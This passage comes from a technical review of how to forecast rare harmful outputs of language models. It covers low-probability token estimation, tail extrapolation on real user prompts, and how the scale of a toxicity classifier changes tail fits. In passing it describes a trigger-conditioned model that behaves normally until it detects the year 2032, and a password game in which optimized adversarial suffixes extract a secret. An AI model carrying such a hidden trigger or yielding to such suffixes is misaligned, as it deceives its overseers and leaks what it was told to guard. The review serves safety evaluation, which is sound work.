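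Like the Gumbel-tail line, the normal curve leaves out any rare kind of query that is missing from the sample. If one query in 100,000 contained a trigger that always produced the token, and the sample included none, the estimate would be about 35 times too low (own calculation). In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a similar concern about a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than observing only its outputs.

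In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption of a normal distribution with a more exact calculation for a simple case. They calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer without running any samples, tracking the mean, the variance and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. However, the networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs, so the result doesn't show that the method works on a trained language model.

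### The first ranking and its loss function

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true frequency r and an estimate r̂, it is

loss = r/r̂ − log(r/r̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high (own calculation), so it penalizes underestimates more heavily. The ratio is upside down in the Alignment Research Center's summary, which would make the loss penalize overestimates more.

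The importance-sampling methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every estimate x into ax^c + b before scoring, choosing the constants to minimize the loss against the true frequencies. Both importance-sampling methods then did better than QLD, and QLD did better than Gaussian Logit Difference, which was barely better than using the single best constant as the estimate for every token. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones.

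The transformation makes this ranking hard to apply to forecasting. A method that overestimated every frequency by a factor of 100 would score just as well, because the constant a could correct the error. Similarly, b would turn an estimate of zero into a sensible value. The scores therefore measure how useful the estimates are to someone who already knows many of the true frequencies, which a forecaster does not.

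### The evaluation without a correction

Parulekar and Liu raise this objection and propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = r^(α−2) ∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with the integral running from r to r̂.

The small constant ε limits the penalty for an estimate of zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The researchers use the true frequencies to score the estimates but not to adjust them first.

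They also propose a new estimation method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) had already used it to estimate how often small random changes to an input make a neural network fail, again with a continuous score that marks failure when it reaches zero. Parulekar and Liu apply it to activations:

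1. Fit a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom to each direction of the whitened activations from 65,536 queries.
2. Start with 2,000 of these activations and compute the logit gap for each.
3. Keep the 40% with the highest gaps and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that takes the gap below the current cutoff.
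5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the cutoff reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that survived each round.

The method needs about 23 rounds to reach a frequency of one in a billion, because 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ (own calculation). It does not require finding a query that produces the token.

Parulekar and Liu reused Wu and Hilton's models, distributions and true frequencies. The table gives the average losses for the models with one, two and four layers, in that order.

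| Method | Equal penalties (α = 1.5) | Heavier penalty for underestimates (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 7.9 / 2,017 / 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

Without the transformation, QLD does much better than both importance-sampling methods, reversing the earlier ranking. Part of the change may come from Parulekar and Liu fixing a bug in the public QLD code that had made its results worse. The importance-sampling losses also depend on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero.

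Even the best results have large errors. With equal penalties, a method would have a loss of 17 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, and 67 if the factor were about 1,300 (own calculation). The worst estimates dominate the average loss, so typical errors are probably smaller.

GA-AMLS does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, and QLD does best when underestimates are penalized more, because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. At α = 2, ignoring ε, an estimate 1,000 times too high gives a loss of about 6, and one 1,000 times too low gives a loss of about 990. A developer who chose QLD to be cautious could still get estimates that are far too low. At least some of its estimates on hexadecimal queries with the two-layer model must have been, because its average loss there was about 14,600, and even an overestimate by a factor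 of a billion would give a loss of only about 20 (own calculation).

With equal penalties, GA-AMLS's lead also depends on which tokens are included. A token with a frequency of one in a billion appears only about four times in 2³² queries, so the estimate used as its true frequency has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. Among tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD was better on the two larger models. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token.

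The frequency of severe underestimates depended on the assumed tail. For 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal queries, Parulekar and Liu found that 8% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with the standard setting, 50% with ten degrees of freedom and 92% with a normal distribution. The assumed tail mattered much less on two other query distributions. A forecaster could not detect these errors by repeating the estimate, because runs for the same token nearly always agreed closely.

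### Sampled responses and longer texts

The step from 0 to 1 occurs only under greedy decoding. If the model samples tokens in the usual way, a target token with a gap of −2 still has e⁻², or about 14%, of the top token's probability. In the example with a mean gap of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, greedy decoding produces the token for one query in 3.5 million, while sampling could produce it for up to one in 3,000 (own calculation).

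Single tokens are also an unrealistic danger, because a developer could block them with a filter, as the Alignment Research Center notes. A fixed string of several tokens still has an exact score, which is the smallest gap at any position in the string, with each gap computed after the string's earlier tokens are in place. Greedy decoding produces the string exactly when this score is positive. But the score's tail has a different shape from that of a single-token gap, so results for single tokens don't show how well a fit would work for strings.

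If many wordings count as the same behavior, the exact score is the highest of these numbers across all the wordings. These models use 48,262 tokens, which can form more than 10⁹³ strings of 20 tokens, and no one can list all the strings that amount to, say, insecure code. A commenter in the forum thread *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?* doubts that tail estimates for a single pass through a model can extend to a chain of generated tokens, because picking the top token is abrupt. A tiny change in one logit can change which token is picked and all the text after it.

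The Alignment Research Center suggests turning a long behavior, such as writing buggy code, into a short one by asking a second model whether the code contains bugs and checking whether its response ends in "YES". This defines the event formally, but as the second model's verdict, which can be wrong.

Other methods work with whole responses and give up the exact gap. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) biases sampling towards completions with rare values of a chosen measure. Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model but regularly shift their budget to partial responses that seem more likely to end in the behavior. This resembles multilevel splitting applied to text, and the score only has to guide the search.

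## Several scores compared on the same user prompts

The logit experiments had known true frequencies, but their queries were random strings of tokens. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They extrapolated five scores in the same way, and no other work comes as close to a direct comparison of scores. As in the string experiments, they checked each forecast against the same score on a larger set of prompts, not against a separate measure of harm.

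### One score on eleven models

The first test used 85,601 English prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat. The score was the probability that a model's response begins with a word from a public list of offensive words. The model gives this probability exactly, so the errors below contain no sampling noise.

The eleven models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each one, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to an evaluation set of 44 prompts and compared its forecast with the highest score in deployment sets of various sizes, repeating each combination 200 times. Every model's median forecast was too low at some of these sizes. For each model, the table shows the factor by which the forecast was too low at the size where it did worst.

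| Model family | How many times too low the median forecast was, by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 8; 1.7B: 46; 4B: 26; 8B: 26; 14B: 28; 32B: 19 |
| Gemma 3 | 270M: 55; 1B: 5; 4B: 34; 12B: 160; 27B: 246 |

For the largest Gemma model, the highest probability in deployment was typically 246 times the forecast. These factors are the least favorable available, and each may come from a different deployment size, so they can't be used to rank the models. They also show no consistent trend with model size.

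A related experiment used a single size, with 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts. The root-mean-square errors for the four smallest Qwen3 models were 1.1, 2.1, 2.6 and 1.9 orders of magnitude (own calculation from the reported squared errors). Jones and colleagues had an average error of 1.67 for the worst-query risk of hazardous strings, but they used larger evaluation sets and a different kind of average.

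### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to rank noise, the curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. They express each in units based on the tail's local slope. One unit is how much the score rises when queries become e (about 2.72) times rarer. In the first section's worked example, where the line's slope was −4.95, one unit is 0.20 on the ψ scale. If the tail is straight, a forecast one unit too high would be right for a deployment 2.72 times as large.

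Rank noise arises because the forecaster must guess how rare each of the ten highest scores is. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one in 1,001, but on a logarithmic scale its true rarity averages about one in 1,780 (own calculation). The fitted line therefore rises too quickly. Regressing log survival on the score, instead of the score on log survival, makes it rise even faster. If the tail is straight and the line is fitted to ten points, the average forecast is 0.79 units too high for a deployment set ten times as large as the evaluation set, and 2.26 units too high for one 1,000 times as large. These numbers are the same for every model and every continuous score.

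A forecaster can remove this bias by reading the line at a smaller deployment size, for which Schwarzer and Niekum derive an exact formula. In the worked example, the forecaster would read the line at about 180,000 queries instead of a million, and the forecast would fall from 0.38 to 0.26 (own calculation). This does not remove the scatter. With 44 evaluation and 891 deployment prompts, forecasts for a perfectly straight tail miss by about 3.2 units (root mean square), and no comparable rule that uses only the ten highest scores could reduce this error below about 2.3.

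Curvature makes the forecast too high for tails lighter than exponential and too low for heavier ones.

If an evaluation set lacks a kind of prompt that is riskier than the rest, the forecast will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum built this problem into an experiment they call the password game, in which a model must keep a secret password from users who try to extract it. Three of the 935 prompts for each password end in a string of tokens that an algorithm had optimized to break the model. A random evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these three (own calculation), in which case its ten highest scores provide no information about them.

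### Five scores and three evaluation sizes

For the comparison of scores, Schwarzer and Niekum used the first English message of each conversation. They applied the five scores to overlapping groups of these prompts:

- Response length is the length of the reply that ChatGPT gave (602,365 prompts).
- The harmful-token score is the probability that Qwen3-0.6B begins its response with one of 38 offensive words (121,097 prompts from conversations marked as toxic or flagged by a moderation classifier).
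- Detoxify toxicity is the output of a public toxicity classifier (602,365 prompts).
- Mean negative log-likelihood measures how improbable Qwen3-0.6B finds ChatGPT's reply, averaged over the reply's tokens (198,656 prompts).
- Total negative log-likelihood is the sum over the same tokens (the same 198,656 prompts).

They converted the harmful-token and Detoxify scores to the ψ scale and left the other three as they were. The table gives the average error in forecasting the highest score, in units of local slope. A positive number means the forecast was too high. Each deployment set was ten times as large as the evaluation set.

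| Score | 1,000 evaluation prompts | 5,000 evaluation prompts | 25,000 evaluation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.58 | 1.85 | 0.99 |
| Harmful-token score | −2.53 | 0.35 | 3.38 |
| Detoxify toxicity | 1.09 | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Total negative log-likelihood | 1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

Rank noise alone would put every entry at about 0.79. Only the error for the mean negative log-likelihood falls steadily to near that value as the evaluation set grows. But this score has no obvious connection to harm, since an improbable reply may just have an unusual style. A forecaster who chose the score with the most regular tail would therefore get one that gives little information about the behavior.

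The harmful-token score has the smallest average error at 5,000 evaluation prompts, but only because its error changes sign near that size. On average, its forecast was well below the true maximum at 1,000 prompts and well above it at 25,000, so a correction estimated at one of these sizes would make the forecast worse at the other.

Total negative log-likelihood is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens. At 5,000 prompts, the forecasts for the mean and for response length were both too high on average, while those for the total were too low. The error for a combined score therefore can't be inferred from the errors for its two components. Individual forecasts for the total also missed by large amounts in both directions. Apart from its sign, the total is the log-probability of a fixed string, like the target strings of Jones and colleagues, but the fit here uses the least probable replies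 instead of the most probable.

Response length can be the behavior of interest instead of a stand-in for one, in which case a forecast of length needs no link function. For example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long responses, because these are costly to generate.

Using more than ten points doesn't help every score. Schwarzer and Niekum varied the number from 10 to 500 for two scores. For response length, the average error followed the prediction for a straight tail, turning negative at around 80 points and reaching −1.51 at 500. For the mean negative log-likelihood, the error rose from 1.13 to 6.65, probably because the line then covered too curved a stretch of the tail.

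The units make it possible to compare a length with a probability, but they don't show how serious an error is. If the true worst-query risk is 10% and the forecast is 2.46 units too high, the forecast would be 25% with the slope from the worked example and 82% in a tail where one unit is 1.0 on the ψ scale (own calculation). The slope also changes along a curved tail, so within a row of the table the signs of the errors are easier to compare than their sizes.

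### Why the same kind of score can err in both directions

In the first test, forecasts were too low for all eleven models, while in the second, the average error was slightly above zero for nearly the same score at 5,000 evaluation prompts. These results are compatible because the tests use different groups of prompts (85,601 and 121,097), and the second covers only Qwen3-0.6B, which had one of the smallest errors in the first. The first test's results are also medians at the worst deployment size, while the second's are means at a fixed ratio of ten.

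The size of the evaluation set probably matters most. The ten highest scores among 44 prompts are the top 23%, so the line describes fairly ordinary toxic prompts and misses the few that make an offensive first word much more likely. With 1,000 prompts, the line describes the top 1%, and the forecast is still too low. With 25,000, it describes the top 0.04%, where the scores may already be leveling off. The results agree at small evaluation sizes, where their settings are most alike. Schwarzer and Niekum did not vary the size and the group of prompts separately, so this explanation is untested. Eshra and colleagues define a tail by the model, the measure and the distribution of prompts together. The results for the harmful-token score suggest that the definition should also include the part of the tail that the evaluation set reaches.

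Some of the error at the largest size comes from how the prompts were drawn. A ratio of ten requires 250,000 deployment prompts, but only 121,097 had a harmful-token score, so Schwarzer and Niekum drew them with replacement. The highest score drawn therefore could not exceed the highest among those 121,097 prompts. For a straight tail, this lowers the expected deployment maximum by about 0.9 units compared with an unlimited supply of prompts (own calculation), which is perhaps a quarter of the error of 3.38.

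At 5,000 evaluation prompts, sampling without replacement was also possible. With it, the average error fell from 1.85 to 0.96 for response length, from 2.46 to 1.60 for Detoxify and from 0.35 to 0.06 for the harmful-token score, but rose from 0.83 to 1.13 for the mean negative log-likelihood. Response length therefore had a lower average error than the mean negative log-likelihood, reversing their order.

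### The bounded-score explanation

After subtracting rank noise and their estimate of curvature, Schwarzer and Niekum still had a large positive remainder for three scores at 5,000 evaluation prompts: 2.36 units for response length, 3.37 for the harmful-token score and 7.80 for Detoxify. They suggest that these scores have an upper limit. The highest deployment score comes close to the limit, but the ten highest evaluation scores lie well below it, so the line extends past the limit and gives an overestimate. A ceiling on string probabilities would have the same effect.

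Two observations support this. In all three cases, the highest scores thin out faster and faster, as in a bounded distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum also ran the analysis on numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which have a hard limit, and found a remainder of 5.65. Smooth unbounded tails gave remainders within 0.05 of zero, and a heavy tail gave about −0.7.

They still don't regard the explanation as confirmed. The remainder depends on their estimate of curvature, which they get by fitting a curve to the scores in a window around the top of the evaluation set. For response length, a narrow window gives a remainder of +5.75 and a wide one gives −1.55. The total error is the same in both cases, but only one of them gives evidence for a limit. They also looked at how the error changed with the size of the evaluation set, but the swings in the table above were too large to settle the question.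 Other mechanisms, or a mixture of several, could produce the same totals.

The three WildChat scores also resemble uniform numbers less than they appear to from the remainders alone. For the uniform numbers, curvature added another +5.86, so the curvature and the remainder both raised the forecast. For the WildChat scores, the estimated curvature was negative, about −1.3, −3.8 and −6.1 (own calculation). If these estimates are right, the scores' tails are heavier than exponential near the top of the evaluation set and flatten only further out, whereas a uniform distribution has no such heavy stretch.

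It is also unclear where a limit would come from. A maximum output length would limit response length. But ψ has no upper limit, so a limit on the other two scores would have to come from the highest probability that any prompt reaches. For Detoxify, the shape of the tail also depends on the scale chosen for the fit.

### Leaks after the first token

The harmful-token score covers only the first word of a response. Offensive words can also come later, and the WildChat tests don't measure how often they do. The password game allows such a check, because its risk score is the probability that the first token of the response is the password.

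For this audit, Schwarzer and Niekum used Qwen3-4B with strict instructions to refuse any attempt to extract the password. They took 21 combinations of a password and a training run, selected 96 prompts for each, and sampled four continuations of up to 64 tokens per prompt, for a total of 8,064. They searched the whole text of each continuation and found that the untrained model leaked the password in 388, or 4.8%. The password was the first token in 218 of these and appeared later in the other 170.

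A perfectly accurate estimate of the first-token probability would therefore have missed 44% of the leaks in this sample and understated the leak rate by a factor of 1.8 (own calculation). The missed share could be larger on ordinary prompts, because a third of the audited prompts were those with the highest first-token risk for their password, which favors leaks at the first token.

A factor of 1.8 is small compared with the forecast errors above. But Schwarzer and Niekum report only totals, so the audit does not show whether the share of late leaks varies between prompts. Such variation would also distort the ranking of the prompts.

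Longer answers depend even less on their first token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied cases where models had answered incorrectly. An edit to the models' internal computation restored the correct first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of these cases, but the complete answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. A single-token password is an easy case for a first-token score because that token is the entire leak.

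### Training against a score

Schwarzer and Niekum developed their analysis to support a proposal to retrain the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. In the password game with Qwen3-0.6B, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Correcting the unchanged model's forecasts with a formula fitted to other passwords reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

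Training can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In an early version of the training, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest leak probability on new passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore blocks every adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's score. This version lowered the highest first-token leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

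Such a number is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the training acts on the score and not on the behavior. Suppose a model leaks the password at the first token in 10% of its responses to a certain prompt and later in another 8%. If training taught it to begin with "The password is", the first-token probability might fall to one in a million while the model still leaked the password in 18% of its responses. The forecast of the score could be exactly right, but anyone who assumed the earlier ratio of leaks to score still held would underestimate the leak rate by a factor of 100,000 (own calculation).

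The audit tested for this shift. Neither the model trained for forecast accuracy nor a model trained only to lower the scores leaked the password anywhere in its 8,064 continuations. If the continuations were independent, the 3/m rule would put the leak rate on these prompts below 0.04%, compared with 2.1% for late leaks alone in the untrained model (own calculation). The training therefore appears to have suppressed the leaks in this experiment instead of moving them. Schwarzer and Niekum also repeated the forecasts with five methods they had not used in training, such as fits to 5 or 20 points. The squared errors fell by factors of 153 to 632 for models of two sizes.

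On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first training runs damaged the models' replies to ordinary prompts, which the risk score could not detect. To preserve normal behavior, Schwarzer and Niekum had penalized changes in the first token the model generates. By default, that token begins a passage of reasoning before the reply, but the risk score concerns the first token of a reply without that reasoning. The penalty therefore left the reply's first token almost unprotected. After training, the models began their replies to all 256 ordinary test prompts with two asterisks. In a closer check of three models, none gave a usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts.

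Reading the replies exposed the problem with these runs, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the runs as evidence for their method. The numerical results had improved. The probability of an offensive first word for the riskiest prompts fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, and the squared forecast error fell by factors of 4.4 to 203, depending on the model's size. The five other forecasting methods also improved in all 60 combinations of method, model size and training run, but they could not expose the problem because they extrapolated the same score.

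They then moved the penalty to the first token of the reply and limited how far training could shift the scores. The squared error on toxic prompts fell by a factor of 3.2 and improved in 33 of 40 held-out prompt sets. The models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The search for late leaks covered only the password game, so it is unknown whether these models use offensive words later in their replies.

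## Toxicity classifier scores and the scale on which they are fitted

Schwarzer and Niekum converted Detoxify's toxicity scores to the ψ scale before extrapolating them. Zhou used the same classifier and got a very heavy tail, a bounded tail and a nearly exponential tail from one set of completions, depending on the scale and the threshold.

Detoxify computes a raw number for each text and converts it into a score s, a probability that the text is toxic. The raw number is the logit of s, log(s/(1 − s)). Zhou used the "original" version, which was trained on labeled Wikipedia comments (Hanu, *Detoxify* documentation).

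Zhou tested whether the tail index can distinguish models that have the same mean toxicity and the same mean among their most toxic tenth of completions. He used 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether models continue them in a toxic way. Four open-weight models each wrote one completion per prompt, and Detoxify scored the completion without the prompt. The risk score here therefore describes a single response, not a query's elicitation probability.

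### Three tail shapes from the same completions

Zhou kept only the scores above a high threshold and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceeded it. In this distribution, the fraction of exceedances larger than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale and ξ the tail index. At ξ = 0 it becomes exp(−y/σ), the exponential tail. An Anderson–Darling test then measured how well the curve fitted, with a p-value below 0.05 counting as a failure.

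| Model | Tail index of the probability, 95th percentile | Fit test | Tail index of the logit, 99th percentile | Fit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | p = 0.080 | 0.00 | p = 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | p = 0.020 | −0.06 | p = 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | p = 0.004 | −0.10 | p = 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | p = 0.002 | −0.18 | p = 0.25 |

On the probability scale, the tails look extremely heavy. A distribution with a tail index of 1 or more has an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. The fit test rejected three of the four curves but passed Qwen's, so the test alone would not have caught the problem.

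The columns differ in both scale and threshold, but for Mistral-Nemo at the 99th percentile, only the scale differs. The index is −1.01 on the probability scale, where the fit test fails, and −0.18 on the logit scale, where it passes. Both fits use the same completions, because the logit transform doesn't change which scores are highest.

Zhou attributes the false readings to the upper limit of the probability scale. Many toxic completions score close to 1, and he argues that this clustering drives the estimated index towards −1. This explains the negative index at the 99th percentile, but it can't produce the positive indices at the 95th.

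### How one tail produces both signs

An exponential tail on the logit scale is enough to produce both signs on the probability scale (own calculation).

1. Suppose the fraction of completions with a logit above x is Ce^(−λx), where λ is the rate at which the tail falls and C is a constant.
2. Since x = log(s/(1 − s)), the fraction with a probability score above s is C((1 − s)/s)^λ.
3. While s is small, 1 − s is close to 1 and the fraction is about Cs^(−λ). This is a power law with a tail index of 1/λ.
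4. Near the ceiling, s is close to 1 and the fraction is about C(1 − s)^λ. This tail ends at 1 and has an index of −1/λ.

With λ = 1, the same tail therefore has an index of about 1 at low scores and −1 near the ceiling, which matches the sign and rough size of Zhou's results. The four indices at the 95th percentile correspond to values of λ between 0.83 and 1.10. The positive index comes from converting logits to probabilities, not from saturation. At low scores, the probability is roughly the exponential of the logit, and exponentiating a variable with an exponential tail always gives a power law.

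The index changes gradually between these extremes. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, calculate the index that describes a tail around a given threshold as the derivative of the ratio of the survival function to the density. For the tail above, this ratio is s(1 − s)/λ, so the index at a threshold u is (1 − 2u)/λ (own calculation). It crosses zero at a score of 0.5, so a forecaster who chose that threshold would find an exponential tail on the probability scale too.

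The value of −1.01 needs more care, because Mistral-Nemo's threshold was not close to 1. Only 14% of its exceedances scored above 0.9, and 9% above 0.95. If the logit tail is exponential above the threshold, these shares imply a λ of about 0.6 and a threshold of about 0.24 (own calculation). With about 300 exceedances, λ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The formula still gives a positive index at a threshold of 0.24.

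However, the curve is fitted to all the exceedances up to the ceiling. If scores were spread evenly between 0.24 and 1, which corresponds to a tail index of −1, about 13% would be above 0.9, close to the observed 14%. The generalized Pareto curve that best fits the assumed tail has an index of about −0.95 (own calculation), so a single exponential logit tail can also account for this result.

The estimate of −1.01 is best read as "at the boundary" of −1, because its second decimal has no meaning. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (Belzile, Dutang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the likelihood has no maximum for indices below −1, because some parameter values make it infinite. It recommends restricting the search to −1 and above, but many software packages don't enforce this limit. The usual standard errors already become misleading below −0.5, and Zhou's whole confidence interval,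 from −1.20 to −0.75, is below that value.

### A tail index belongs to a score on a scale

The logit is also only one possible scale, although Zhou calls the tail index on it the true tail shape. A tail index describes how the highest values of a particular score are spaced on a particular scale, so toxicity as a yes-or-no behavior has a frequency but no tail index. Any strictly increasing transform of the score preserves the order of the completions and the number above each threshold, but it changes the spacing used to extrapolate.

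The choice of scale also affects tail estimates for physical measurements. Wadsworth and colleagues analyzed the height of waves in the North Sea and the square of that height, which is proportional to the drag force on an offshore structure. The tail index was −0.12 for the height, which implies a maximum possible wave, and +0.11 for its square, which implies no maximum. Neither 95% interval included zero. The estimated level that waves exceed once in 100 years was 14.7 meters using the height and 16.3 meters using its square.

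The effect of the scale can be much larger further into the tail. Shekhawat (2014), in *Improving extreme value statistics*, imagines two analysts who receive 100 boxes of ten metal disks and study the largest disk in each box. The disks' areas follow an exponential distribution. One analyst fits a curve to the radius and the other to the area, and both curves match the true distribution reasonably well over the range of the data. For a radius that the largest disk exceeds in one box out of 10,000, the curve fitted to areas gives a forecast of about one in 14,000, while the curve fitted to radii gives about one in 2.2 million.

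Moving the data to a new scale changes the forecast if the forecaster fits the same standard curve there, but not if the forecaster transforms the curve to match. *Exponentiated Generalized Pareto Distribution* (2017) shows that fitting the transformed distribution to the logarithms of the data gives the same parameters as fitting the original distribution to the original values.

The next table applies this to a toxicity score. Suppose the logit tail is exactly exponential with λ = 1 and one completion in 1,000 scores above 0.5. Four forecasters estimate how many completions will score above 0.99. Each plots the logarithm of the survival function on a different scale and extends the tangent to the true curve at 0.5 (own calculation).

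| Scale of the straight line | Forecast frequency of scores above 0.99 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the score | 1 in 3,900 | 25 times too high |
| Score itself | 1 in 7,100 | 14 times too high |
| Logit | 1 in 99,000 | none, by assumption |
| ψ | 1 in 354,000 | 3.6 times too low |

All four forecasts give the same number of completions scoring above 0.5 and the same rate of decline in the tail at that score. If the tail were straight on the ψ scale instead, only the last forecast would be right.

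The logit and ψ scales are nearly the same, up to a constant, for scores close to 1, but they differ at low scores. On the ψ scale, the tail in this example has a slope of −4.7 at a score of 0.01, −2.6 at 0.1 and −1.05 at 0.9 (own calculation). A line fitted to low scores is therefore too steep for high scores and gives forecasts that are too low. Schwarzer and Niekum estimated curvature in the same direction for Detoxify near the top of their evaluation set, though their forecasts were too high overall.

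A forecaster can use the data to help choose the scale. Shekhawat fits a power transform together with the tail and keeps the tail index at zero, while Wadsworth and colleagues estimate both the power and the index and include the uncertainty about the scale in the forecast. Both approaches still depend on the chosen family of transforms. Power transforms also require positive values, so they can't be applied directly to the logits of scores below 0.5, which are negative.

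A related problem with rating scales that have few levels is that merging levels can change how models rank. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had judge models rate the severity of factual errors by 21 models from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, then estimated how quickly the number of errors falls as severity rises (the slope). Among pairs of models with nearly equal error rates, 31 had slopes whose confidence intervals did not overlap, and 85 did with human-consensus ratings. This seems to contradict Zhou's finding that the tail shape adds nothing, but the new ranking of the models had a correlation with the original of only 0.43 when Wang merged the nine levels into seven, and 0.16 when Wang merged them into five.

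The results also depended on which part of the scale was used for the fit. Wang's method chose a separate starting point for each model, and larger dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) then tended to have heavier tails. When every fit started at 1.5, the relationship reversed. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from fitting different parts of the scale. In the judge-scored results, the two models Wang uses as his main example have different starting points, 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B.

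Wang also used slopes from errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5, and the other 17 were too low. He attributes this to hard questions making errors more severe at every level, an effect that a slope from easy questions can't capture.

### What the logit transform cannot repair

Zhou recommends the logit scale for classifiers that output probabilities. This scale removes the artificial ceiling at 1 and improves the fit, but it can't add information that the classifier's score lacks.

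He gives three Mistral-Nemo completions with scores near the ceiling. In the first, a character talks about committing a murder; the second is a football fan's rant about a losing team; and the third reports two passengers swearing in an argument. Their scores are 0.9956, 0.9951 and 0.9978, a range of less than 0.003. On the logit scale they become 5.42, 5.31 and 6.12, and the reported argument still ranks above the talk of murder. With λ = 1, a completion with the highest of these logits would be about 2.2 times rarer than one with the lowest (own calculation). The transform therefore makes a negligible difference in scores large enough to affect a tail fit, with no evidence that it reflects a difference in harm.

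If a classifier gives two texts the same score, no transform of that score can distinguish them. Rounding can cause such ties. With five decimals, the highest score below 1 is 0.99999, which has a logit of 11.5, and the next is 1.00000, whose logit is infinite (own calculation). A forecaster can avoid ties from rounding by saving the raw logits, but this doesn't help if the logits themselves level off for clearly toxic text.

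A text with a higher score is also not necessarily more harmful. A classifier trained on toxicity labels estimates how likely a text is to deserve the label, and that estimate can be close to 100% for a mild insult. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, an article by Detoxify's developers, reports that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7%, and 0.05% without "stupid". If the developers used the same version of the classifier as Zhou, this complaint ranks above both the murder threat and the football rant.

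That one word raises the sentence's score by 13.4 units on the logit scale. With λ = 1, completions exceed the score with the word about 660,000 times less often than the score without it (own calculation, extending the exponential tail down to the lower score). Hanu warns that Detoxify is likely to classify text with swearing or insults as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. The upper tail of its scores may therefore largely reflect how often a model uses such words. Those scores could be a reasonable stand-in for offensive language, but a poor one for threats or incitement without profanity.

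### A score without a ceiling

To see whether the difficulties were specific to Detoxify, Zhou scored the same completions by their mean negative log-likelihood per token, with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. This score has no upper limit. The comparison included the four models and a version of Qwen with random noise added to its input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens.

The fit test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for all five at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles. The estimated indices at the 95th percentile ranged from −0.35 to 0.13, but they mean little when the distribution doesn't fit. Removing a ceiling is therefore not enough to make a tail regular.

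Zhou suggests that the highest scores come from a mixture of unusual texts, such as a fragment of JavaScript in the middle of a sentence, a leftover end marker and a list of odd formatting instructions. Each kind of text could have its own tail, and the dominant kind could change as the threshold rises. Separating the tails would require a score designed for one kind of content or a model of several tails at once, because a transform can't separate them.

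Schwarzer and Niekum had more success with a similar score on ChatGPT's replies. Its forecasts were the most regular of the five they compared. The two studies used different texts and judges and asked different questions. A fit test with about 1,450 exceedances can detect deviations too small to matter for a forecast ten times as far out, so a rejection doesn't show how large the forecast error would be.

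### Small samples and selected thresholds

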